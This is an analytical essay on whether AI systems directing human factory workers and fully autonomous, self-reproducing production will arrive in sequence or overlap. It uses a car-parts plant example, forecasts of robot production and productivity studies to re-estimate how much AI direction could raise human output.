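# Will AI-directed human labour and fully autonomous production arrive one after the other or side by side?

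## What are the two stages, and what would count as sequence or overlap?

AI-directed human labour is physical work that people do while AI systems plan it, instruct the workers and check the result. Fully autonomous production is production in which machines under AI control do all of the work, including maintaining themselves and making more machines. Several researchers who study advanced AI and the economy expect the two to come in that order. Planning and advising need no robots, so AI systems would first direct human workers in factories and on building sites, and machines would replace those workers later. It is much less clear how long the first stage would last, or whether it would form a separate period at all.

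The answer matters for both economic growth and factory workers. Human workers can become only so efficient, however good their instructions, and they cannot be manufactured. Production by machines that build machines can keep growing until materials or energy run short. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, calls the ever faster growth that would result an industrial explosion. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The order of the two stages also determines whether factory workers spend years taking instructions from software or go straight from their present jobs to competing with robots.

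### One plant, run three ways

A car-parts plant with 1,000 employees would have about 720 people making the parts and moving them around if its staffing matched US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the American industry in May 2022. It would also have about 44 managers, 63 people in engineering and drafting, 52 office workers, 55 people who install, maintain and repair machinery, eight electricians and seven buyers. The rest would belong to smaller groups.

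When people run the plant, a planning clerk decides which brackets the presses will make on Monday, an engineer works out the settings, an operator fits the die (the shaped tool that forms the steel), and an inspector measures what comes out. Robot arms may do some of the welding, but people program their motions and decide what they weld.

In the stage of AI-directed human labour, the same plant keeps its building and presses. Workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, as Forethought describes, and an AI system that tracks the orders, the stock and the state of every machine talks to them as they work. It tells the operator which die to fetch and which bolt is still loose, and it checks the bracket through the camera. When a press jams, the nearest person can try to clear it, even if they have never repaired one. The roughly 200 people who worked mainly at desks have little left to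 do there, and some move to the factory floor.

In the plant without people, machines load the presses, measure the brackets, clear the jam, replace the worn bearing and unload the steel lorry. Such a plant probably would not keep its old layout for long. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that production demands dexterity because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A drill that no human will hold needs no grip or trigger and can sit directly on the robot's arm.

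### What "autonomous" can mean

People use the word for at least three different achievements, and the gaps between them are large.

The most modest version of fully autonomous production is a factory floor without workers. In the car-parts plant, that would remove most of the 720 people who make and move the parts. The plant would still need its mechanics, electricians and engineers, because the presses would soon stop without them.

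Running a whole plant without workers is harder, because machines must also make repairs, clean, receive goods and order supplies, and much of this work is irregular. Even without workers of its own, the plant depends on people at the steelworks, the power station and the firm that builds its robots.

An industrial system that can reproduce itself runs without such people. It is an array of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which together can produce everything in the array. It is not a single robot that copies itself, which Forethought considers unlikely. Such a system has a maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest it could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), calls this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it. The system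 need not cover the whole economy. It must include construction, machining, assembly, mining and energy, but Binder says that whether AI can replace lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to the growth rate.

Fully autonomous production, in the strict sense, is a production system that can reproduce itself. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that growth rises sharply once automation is complete enough for machines to replicate themselves. A country could have thousands of factory floors without workers and still be far from having such a system.

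### Where the two-stage idea comes from

An early fictional version appears in Brain's 2003 story *Manna*, in which the robotic takeover begins with software at a burger restaurant in North Carolina. The first wave of machines replaces the middle managers and gets more work out of the minimum-wage staff.

The idea entered the discussion of advanced AI largely through the researcher Carl Shulman's 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman described a worker with no training in the trade who wears a smartphone on a headset and is coached by an AI better than any human coach. Robots were part of his "first phase" from the beginning. AI-directed people, the existing robot industry and converted car plants would all build robots at the same time, and in less than a year the robots would outproduce human physical labour.

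In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes factories going from human-run to "AI-directed using human physical labor" and then to "soon being fully run by swarms of robots". He expected the last step to follow quickly. He allowed that robotics might cause a few years of delay but did not expect more. The essay also uses the phrase "industrial explosion", about a year before Davidson and Hadshar built a scheme around it.

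*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, describes both stages in a single chapter. During 2028, an AI system uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct people in every detail of factory construction, and by the end of the year the new factories produce a million robots a month.

Davidson and Hadshar then named the stages and added a third, nanotechnology, in which machines build things at the atomic scale. Their note, which they call rough, contains two accounts that do not quite agree. One is a sequence, in which AI-directed labour reaches the natural limits of the human body and "at that point" further demand drives the development of robots. The other, which they introduce with the words "in practice", looks much more like overlap, with the human share of physical work shrinking gradually as robots improve. They never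 committed very firmly to the claim that the stages come one after the other, so it would be a mistake to read the diagram as their forecast.

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, uses similar words to make a different two-phase claim, about the labour market. Leicht expects AI to behave at first like earlier automation, with some people losing their jobs while total employment stays roughly level, and perhaps five years later to displace workers of all kinds. This could happen whether or not AI ever directs human workers.

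### Starting is not the same as taking over

Autonomous production could be said to arrive when the first such plant opens, when such plants are common, or when they supply most of what gets made. The first of these dates can come years before the last, even if growth is extremely fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a toy model in which an autonomous sector starts from nothing beside the ordinary economy, reinvests all its output and also receives a fixed share of national income every year. The sector takes about five years to match the ordinary economy's output if that share is 13%, and about twelve years if it is 0.1%.

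One stage can start before the other and still overlap with it. Suppose AI direction begins in year 0 and spreads until year 10, while the first autonomous production begins in year 4. Direction starts four years earlier, and both then grow for the next six years.

In a sequence, AI-directed labour nears its limit before autonomous production supplies a substantial share of output. In an overlap, both grow at the same time for a substantial period. Both definitions depend on what counts as "substantial", and some disputes are probably only about that. Someone who sets the bar at 2% of output will find overlap almost everywhere, while someone who sets it at 30% will see a sequence in the same history.

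Two other outcomes are possible. The first stage might hardly happen. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job already has the skills to operate a robot, and if robots were also available, there would be little reason to equip millions of workers with headsets. Or the second stage might never finish, because some tasks prove too hard to automate or because people choose to keep doing them. Partial automation, where machines do part of a process and people do the rest, would then be permanent.

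These outcomes differ in the shares of physical work done by people without AI direction, by AI-directed people and by autonomous machines. The simplest way to measure these shares is to count the hours of human labour the work would otherwise take, leaving out work that presses and pre-programmed robot arms already do. A person who steers a robot remotely still counts as a person. The percentages below are invented, and only illustrate what each pattern would look like.

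| Pattern | Who does the work | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | undirected people / AI-directed people / autonomous machines | 90 / 10 / 0 | 15 / 80 / 5 | 5 / 15 / 80 |
| Overlap | same | 90 / 9 / 1 | 40 / 35 / 25 | 5 / 15 / 80 |
| First stage skipped | same | 97 / 2 / 1 | 55 / 5 / 40 | 15 / 5 / 80 |
| Lasting partial automation | same | 90 / 9 / 1 | 40 / 35 / 25 | 10 / 45 / 45 |

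Overlap and lasting partial automation have the same figures in every column except the last. An observer in the middle of the transition could not tell them apart from the shares alone, and would need a reason to think that the remaining human tasks would or would not soon be automated.

Shares can also mislead about jobs. If people do 100 units of physical work today, and later do 120 while machines do 380, the human share falls to 24% even though people are working more. Binder thinks it plausible that more people would crowd into factories during an investment boom in robots. The shares of AI-directed human labour and autonomous production can both rise only while people not directed by AI still do some of the work. After that, one share can rise only if the other falls, even if the amounts of both keep growing.

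The answer may differ between places, and even between tasks in the same building. In the car-parts plant, driverless carts might move the pallets years before any machine could rebuild a gearbox. If every task passed strictly from undirected people to AI-directed people to machines, but on different dates, the two stages would overlap for a long time in the plant as a whole. The same is true of industries and countries. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine special economic zones where governments waive the usual rules, and the order of events could be quite different inside such a zone than outside it.

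### Complements, substitutes and the scarcest task

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when more of one makes the other less needed. AI planning and manual labour are mostly complements, because once planning costs next to nothing, plants run short of manual workers. Robots, however, are mostly substitutes for manual labour. The same progress in AI can therefore raise demand for manual workers for some years and then destroy it once capable robots become cheap.

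The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. When the price of machine work falls 10% relative to human work, firms raise the ratio of machine work to human work by about 5% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by about 20% if it is 2.

Suppose the plant needs planning, $P$, and handwork, $H$, in equal importance. Both start at 1 and output starts at 100. A standard formula for output is

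$$Y = 100\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Now AI makes planning ten times as plentiful and the number of hands stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to about 433. With an elasticity of 0.5 it rises only to about 182, and no amount of extra planning will ever push it past 200. Below an elasticity of one, the scarcest task sets a ceiling.

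The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their preliminary model of the next 75 years, output stays limited by the tasks that people still perform, even after machines have taken over most of the others. Binder considers this less of a problem because the people whom machines replace can move to the remaining tasks. If humans must still handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. In the car-parts industry, 55 of every 1,000 employees are mechanics, so production could grow about 18-fold if repair were the only job left and all the other employees moved into it.

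The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different stages of automation. Jones and Tonetti discuss growth while automation spreads through the economy over decades, and Binder discusses the room for further growth once automation is nearly complete. But Binder's multiple assumes that a press operator can become a competent mechanic fairly quickly. AI direction could be one way to make that happen, if it works as Shulman imagined.

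## Why might AI-directed labour come first?

In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar give an argument about order that comes down to four premises:

1. AI systems will master mental tasks before physical ones. Firms have plenty of data on mental work, such as documents and meeting notes, while data on physical work are expensive to gather. Mental tasks are also entirely virtual, which avoids many of the frictions of the physical world.
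2. Software copies instantly and robots do not. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, manufacturers would need years to build millions.
3. Directing people takes only mental ability, so an AI system that can plan and explain physical work can start with the workers a firm already employs.
4. People can work only so efficiently. Once AI direction has brought them close to that limit, further demand for physical labour drives the development of robots that replace them.

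The first three premises show only that AI direction starts before autonomous production. To show that the two stages happen in sequence, the fourth premise is also needed, and Davidson and Hadshar do not hold to it strictly. In their more gradual account, people end up with only the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage, the ones where machines improve on them least. Their claim is therefore mostly about which stage begins first. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation from January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill put the phases in the same order.

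The fourth premise is the weakest. A limit on human work is one reason to develop robots, but firms that want to save on wages already have another. Investors put roughly $3 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, according to industry figures in State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. They invested this money when output was far below the limit on human work, which Davidson and Hadshar put at about ten times today's physical output.

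### Does general AI bring robot control with it?

Progress so far fits the first premise well. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all visible progress in AI has been in knowledge work. Public evidence about robots consists mostly of demonstration videos, and a video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

Davidson and Hadshar also support the premise because they think mental tasks cover a narrower range than physical ones, especially in key fields such as AI research. This reason is less convincing here. It may hold for AI research, but running a car-parts plant is a much broader job, in which the AI has to deal with late steel, a cracked die and an operator who misunderstood the last instruction. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI agents could not yet manage a vending machine profitably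 and were worse than people at learning on the job. AI might therefore take over its own development some time before it could run a factory.

Binder raises a more fundamental objection, that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, so the AI must already be good at spatial reasoning, predicting how objects behave and controlling things in real time. Binder does not think the machines are the problem either. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they have since built undersea structures and performed surgery through machines. If a surgeon can operate through a robot arm, the arm is good enough, and the missing part is a replacement for the surgeon. Even crude hands can do useful work, since amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid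 fingers and no sense of touch.

This is good evidence of what machines can do but weaker evidence of what they cost. As Binder says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so these machines rarely had to compete with ordinary workers on price.

Binder's claim concerns an AI that can do *every* remote job, which also makes it hard to use against the two-stage idea. Directing a press operator takes much less. The AI has to know which die comes next and notice a loose bolt, but it can leave balance, grip and force to the operator. A robot's controller has to get all of those right many times a second. So an AI system could become able to direct people several years before it was general enough for Binder's argument to apply.

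Some researchers doubt that today's methods lead to robot control at all. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the approaches that worked for language do not work for robotics. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics rejects the idea that more training data is the answer. The research group Epoch AI has a narrower concern, that most demonstrations show robots tuned for specific tasks in specific settings and their skills may not transfer.

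None of this refutes Binder's claim, which is about an AI that does not exist yet. If LeCun is right, that AI is probably further away, and there will be a longer period in which systems plan well but handle objects badly. That would strengthen the case that AI-directed labour will come before fully autonomous production.

### Bad brains or bad bodies?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not very useful today. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body also lasts for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost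 a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

If Cotra is right, better AI would make existing robot designs useful almost immediately, and manufacturers would mainly have to build more of them. Lee's view implies that engineers would still have hardware problems to solve after the AI is ready. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though someone might have to redesign the world's machines "to have bigger knobs".

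Among those who have given numerical estimates, Lee comes closest to predicting a long first stage. He thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He also hopes people would not put up with it. The third premise omits the need for workers who are willing to follow an AI's directions, and considers only the mental ability needed to give them. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this need when they say that the speed of the roll-out will depend on human adaptability and regulation.

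The two also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could also work things out by trial and error. Either view favours AI direction as the first stage, because a plant can draw on its workers' knowledge until AI systems have learned enough to run it without them.

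### Early robots and existing machines

The order could also be reversed. A robot that stacks boxes does not need to write a production plan, so capable robots might spread widely while people still do the planning. Driverless taxis are already an example, since companies deployed them without waiting for an AI that could run the business. Trades like this would skip the stage in which AI directs human workers.

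So far, specialised robots have automated one task at a time. A car-parts plant would need a different one for almost every job, and some jobs, such as clearing a jam, are rarely the same twice. Cotra expects mining, power construction and robot maintenance to require general-purpose machines. Specialised robots could therefore cut short the stage of AI-directed labour in some occupations, but they probably could not replace it across industry.

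If a very capable AI appeared tomorrow, it would depend on people for nearly all physical work, which billions of them already do. Instructing a person step by step is clumsy, and an AI system might do better to refit an old factory and run the equipment itself, but few existing machines could make use of such control. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots and 81,000 four-legged ones in 2025. They also built 33 million wheeled robots, but most of those were vacuum cleaners, and the 16 million drones cannot do jobs like changing a bearing. The 570,000 robot arms are more useful, although an arm bolted to the floor can work only on what someone brings to it.

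Denain and Rivière also estimate how long the shortage would last. In their scenario, demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become extremely useful. Much of 2028 is spent building factories, which takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant is quicker. Precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints, would also run short, since current world output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

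If robot production reached 10 million a year, and each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, one year's production would replace 30 million workers. That is only 1.5% of the world's two billion physical workers, but it would probably be enough to staff the factories of a large industrial country. The first stage could therefore be much shorter in a country that gets the robots early than in the world as a whole.

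These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* includes robots that build robots and assumes that all machinery runs day and night. Even so, the number of robots in its model takes about four years after full automation to pass 20 million. The second premise therefore looks fairly safe. Even if Binder is right that general AI brings robot control with it, the AI would still have far more human workers than robots to direct for a few years.

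### The gap between two dates

Most of the disagreement comes down to two dates: when AI becomes good enough to run a workplace, and when robots become good enough and numerous enough to staff a substantial share of workplaces. If $M$ is the year in which AI can manage the work, $R$ the year in which a robot can do it at a reasonable cost, and $S$ the number of years manufacturers need to build enough of those robots, then

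$$\text{gap} = (R - M) + S.$$

If Binder is right, $R - M$ could be close to zero, but $S$ would change little. On Denain and Rivière's figures, $S$ is probably at least three years worldwide. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. He cites a company whose pavement delivery robots seemed to work perfectly well six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they needed too much maintenance and earned too little.

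There are few direct forecasts of $M$. The nearest substitute is the date when AI can do AI research without people, and forecasters have recently moved their estimates of it much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, the most optimistic of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a more cautious estimate of a little under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, though this is almost double the previous estimate. Such an AI might still manage a factory poorly at first, but it could presumably help develop one that does it better.

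The forecasting platform Metaculus has several questions relevant to $R$, each with few forecasters. On one, 19 people estimated that commercially available robots will be able to build a personal computer by August 2030. On another, 16 expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. In October 2025, the median date for a reliable household robot was also August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. Forecasters have also become more confident that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, raising the probability from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026.

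People who sell robots, or the chips inside them, expect this sooner. The chief executive of Neura Robotics predicted in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* that machines would take every physical task in two to five years. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would match human ability that year, according to *Media Monitor*. Neither forecast deserves much weight without evidence from customers.

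Subtracting one group's date from another's gives only a crude estimate of the gap. If AI can manage factories in 2027, a robot can build a house in 2032, and manufacturers then need three years to produce such robots in the millions, the gap is eight years. The real gap could easily be shorter. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, superhuman AI researchers would have five years to work on robotics before the Metaculus date. Huge investment could also shorten $S$, and Metaculus forecasters give an 80% chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

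Cotra and Lee forecast a later milestone, an AI population that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. This is close to fully autonomous production in the strict sense, and harder to achieve than staffing factories. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

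Cotra's reasoning also implies a fairly short gap. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to be able to make some research progress without people within a couple of years. A couple of years after that, AI would matter more to research than people do, and within another year people would only slow it down. AI would therefore take over research completely in about five years. AI systems would then learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and the main remaining work would be installing them in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for them to operate. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years, which leaves about five years for these steps. The period of AI-directed labour could last longer than that if AI became able to direct workers before it had fully taken over research.

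### What a gap of one, five or fifteen years would imply

How much a given gap matters depends on how fast AI direction spreads. Suppose it spreads at a steady pace from no workplaces to all those where it is useful. The table gives the share of these workplaces it would have reached by the time robots could staff a substantial share of them.

| Gap | Direction takes 3 years to spread | 10 years | 20 years |
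|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 years | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 15 years | 100% | 100% | 75% |

If the gap were one year, most workers would never take instructions from an AI system. The car-parts plant might try headsets on one production line and then order robots for the whole building. Kokotajlo seems to allow for something like this. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, superintelligent AI controls today's most advanced robots directly, and unskilled workers coached by phone are only a possible intermediate step. But a gap this short is hard to reach if $S$ alone is three years. It would probably require $R$ to come before $M$, with manufacturers already building capable robots in large numbers while AI was still a poor manager.

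A five-year gap could produce either a sequence or an overlap, depending on how fast AI direction spread. If it reached every suitable workplace in three years, the result would look like a short sequence, with two years left before robots arrived in large numbers. If it took ten years, half of those workplaces would still be under human direction when the robots arrived, so some plants would be giving workers headsets while others were replacing their workers with robots.

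Lee's view implies that AI direction would begin roughly 15 years before robots could take over much of the work, so workplaces would usually adopt one and then the other. A press operator who was 30 when AI direction began would be 45 by the end of that gap, and would have spent a large part of a career under it. Even so, if AI direction took 20 years to spread, a quarter of suitable workplaces would not have adopted it after 15 years, and some of those might go straight to robots.

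## How much could AI direction add to what people produce?

Davidson and Hadshar's limit on human work, about ten times today's physical output, is the product of three rough guesses. In their Forethought note, they suppose that AI direction would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over the office jobs. The product is 12, which they report as "~10X". This limit matters for the order of the two stages because it caps how much AI-directed labour can add to output. If the true multiple is closer to 2 or 3, the first stage would add much less.

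### How much better are the best workers?

The worker figure rests on studies of how much output varies among people doing the same job. Researchers usually express this as a standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average. If output follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), a worker one standard deviation above the average outperforms about 84% of the others. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) puts the standard deviation at about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in the most complex jobs, excluding sales. At 19%, if the average press operator makes 100 brackets an hour, an operator at the 84th percentile makes 119.

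Davidson and Hadshar take the best workers to be three standard deviations above average, which puts their output at 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. The percentages for simple and medium jobs give nearly the same figures, 1.57 and 1.96. But only about one worker in 740 is that good. To achieve a gain of that size in the car-parts plant, where about 720 people make and move parts, AI direction would have to raise the average worker to the level of the single best one.

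Some of that gap comes from knowledge and attention, which an AI coach can supply, and some from strength, speed and steady hands, which it can't. The correlations in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) hint at the proportions. General mental ability correlates with job performance at 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs, 0.40 in semi-skilled jobs and 0.23 in completely unskilled ones. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in performance associated with mental ability, which is about a third, 16% and 5%. Know-how differs from mental ability, so good instructions might close more of the gap than these shares suggest. Still, an AI coach seems to have the least to correct in the simplest manual jobs.

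David Manheim objected that assuming a normal distribution presupposes the answer. If output has a fat tail, so that a few people produce many times the average, a bell curve misses them. Benjamin Todd replied that studies of ordinary jobs usually do find something close to a normal distribution, and that clearly skewed distributions appear mainly in elite knowledge work. Todd had reviewed this evidence with Max Daniel for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). The review lists several conditions that produce fat tails, including output that can scale without a ceiling, complex and autonomous work, and markets where the winner takes most of the sales. None of these describes feeding a press, and a worker who follows an AI system's instructions has even less autonomy than before.

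Todd is probably right about the shape of the curve, but the review implies that it is much wider than Davidson and Hadshar assume. According to 80,000 Hours, the top 1% of workers in many regular jobs account for 3–4% of output, so on average they produce three to four times the mean. On a normal curve with a standard deviation of 32%, they would produce only 1.85 times the mean. Part of the gap may arise because some of the "regular" jobs are complex. Hunter and colleagues also corrected for measurement error, and such error makes workers look more different than they are.

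The width of the curve matters more than its shape. A lopsided (lognormal) curve with the same standard deviations would raise the figures for the best workers only from 1.57 to about 1.7 and from 1.96 to about 2.4. But an appendix to the Forethought note cites a study that valued performance in dollars and found that workers three standard deviations up were 25 times as productive as the median. Using that figure in the main estimate would make the total 150. This is hard to believe of a press operator, whose output can't exceed what the press can stamp.

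Manheim's objection has more force in repair work. If rebuilding a gearbox takes 20 steps and a mechanic gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. An AI system that checks every step through a camera could plausibly improve a mechanic's reliability by a similar amount. But mechanics are only 55 of the plant's 1,000 employees.

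### How much better are the best firms?

Economists compare firms by total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. Davidson and Hadshar assume a rise of only two standard deviations in this measure, because AI without advanced robots could improve a firm's planning much faster than its machines. The studies they use imply a gain of 1.7 to 3.7 times, and their own estimate is about three.

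More recent American data give a slightly lower figure. Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity*, report a standard deviation of about 0.48 in the logarithm of productivity among factories in the same industry. A plant one standard deviation above the average therefore makes $e^{0.48} \approx 1.6$ times as much as an average plant from the same inputs, and a plant two above makes about 2.6 times as much.

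However, advice can't necessarily close a productivity gap between plants. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, calls total factor productivity a residual, the part of output that measured inputs don't explain. A plant can therefore look efficient because it has better materials than the accounts show, or because weak competition lets it charge more.

Equipment also explains a good deal of the difference between plants. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), a data release produced with the Census Bureau, a plant at the 75th percentile of its industry made about 2.6 times as much per hour worked in 2021 as one at the 25th. Accounting for all inputs reduces the ratio to about 1.7. Measured in logarithms, a little over half of the gap remains, and the rest presumably arises because some plants give each worker more machinery and materials. The gap also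 depends on the product. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, a business fairly close to car parts, the ratio was only 1.31, so raising a weak plant to the level of a strong one would add less than a third to its output.

Management accounts for only part of what remains. In *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues surveyed 32,000 American factories and attributed about a fifth of the spread in productivity to management practices, such as how a plant sets targets and tracks its results. If AI direction closed a fifth of the logarithmic gap between an average plant and one two standard deviations above it, output would rise by about 21%. Research and development accounts for about another fifth of the spread and information technology for about a tenth, and AI could presumably help with those too. Closing the half of the gap attributed to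 these three causes would raise output by about 62%, but the causes probably overlap, so this estimate is likely high.

The best direct evidence comes from a field experiment in India. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013, *Does Management Matter?*) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with plants that did not get the full programme. The trial covered only 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. The research group Innovation Growth Lab reports that in the treated plants, quality defects fell by about a third, stocks fell by about a sixth and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. That is a large gain from advice, but it would take seven successive gains of that size to triple productivity.

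There are reasons to expect more from AI than from consultants. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information, which AI could supply cheaply to every plant. They also found that limits on managers' time kept the better firms from expanding and driving out the worse ones, and these limits would loosen if AI did the managing. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) found that by 2017, after the consultants had left, about half of the practices adopted in the experiment had lapsed, although the treated plants were still well ahead of the others. An AI system that talks to workers all day could keep reminding them to follow the practices.

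### Do the two factors overlap?

Multiplying the worker factor by the firm factor probably counts some gains twice. When an AI system tells an operator which die to fetch, the minutes saved reflect both better individual work and better planning. In data that record only hours, a plant with unusually good workers will also look well run.

Blackwood and colleagues tried to take workers' skills out of the comparison by weighting each plant's hours according to the average national wage for the occupations it employs. The gap between strong and weak plants hardly changed. This is weak evidence that there is little overlap, because the measure treats every press operator as identical, and the worker factor is about differences between one press operator and another. When they allowed for more complicated relationships, the mix of jobs, tasks and skills accounted for a substantial part of the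 gap. Plants with a larger share of scientific and engineering staff tended to be more productive. If the engineers are the cause, which the data can't establish, AI direction could give every plant the benefit of a large engineering department.

Good and bad workers largely average out in a plant with hundreds of them, so the overlap probably comes more from how the plant organises the work than from who works there. An operator in a well-run plant already gets clear instructions and loses little time to stoppages, so the average operator there may be closer to the best one. Multiplying two by three is right only if the full gap among workers remains after the plant has become one of the best in its industry. Davidson and Hadshar themselves use a lower factor, two to four, when they estimate how much AI control could speed up the growth of a robot industry. They call a factor of six "aggressive"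 in that case, given how hard it is to build factories quickly.

### Where would the extra manual workers come from?

Moving office workers into manual jobs can double the manual workforce only if at least half of all workers are already in offices. If a share $m$ of workers already does manual work, the move can multiply the manual workforce by at most $1/m$, which is 1.4 when $m$ is 70% and 1.25 when it is 80%. In the car-parts plant, about 783 of the 1,000 employees make, move or repair things, so sending everyone else to the factory floor would increase that group by 28%.

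A rich country with many office workers could come close to doubling what its people produce. The world as a whole almost certainly could not, since most of its workers already do manual work. Farm workers could move into factories if tractors replaced them in the fields, but that would change what they produce without adding to the number of manual workers. Some office workers would also rather retire early or live on savings than do manual work.

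Shulman got a much bigger number for rich countries by counting hand movements instead of jobs. In the interview with Patel, he suggested that physical motion makes up perhaps 10% of the work people do, because even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. Without those pauses, their hands could do ten times as much. But the first factor already includes the productivity gained when workers no longer have to stop and think, so using 10 in place of 2 would raise the total to 60 partly by counting the same time twice. People would also tire, and a press would still take just as long to stamp a bracket.

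Extra workers also need something to work with. Economists often estimate what more labour adds from the share of income that goes to workers, although Syverson notes that this is valid only under strong assumptions, including perfect competition. In the United States, that share was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Quartz (2026). At that share, doubling the workforce with the same equipment multiplies output by $2^{0.537}$, or about 1.45. A plant whose machines stand idle at night could do better by adding a night shift, but a plant that already runs around the clock doesn't have that option.

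The same calculation can be applied to Shulman's estimate for poor countries. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. From this Shulman inferred that AI coaching might make typical workers five to ten times as productive, on what he called "a naive view" that ignores the time needed to build new tools for them. If coaching made every worker as useful as ten but nobody supplied new tools, the calculation gives only about a 3.4-fold rise in output.

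Poor countries seem to have more room for better management. Syverson cites research in which plants at the 90th percentile in China and India produced over five times as much from the same measured inputs as plants at the 10th. In the United States, the ratio is between two and three. Yet the consultants working in India raised productivity by 17%, in firms with plenty to improve.

### Recalculating the total

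The table recomputes the estimate under three sets of assumptions.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better individual work | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Better-run firms | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| More manual workers | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2 |
| **Total with enough new equipment** | **1.8** | **3.4** | **12** |
| **Total with today's equipment** | **1.6** | **2.9** | **8.7** |

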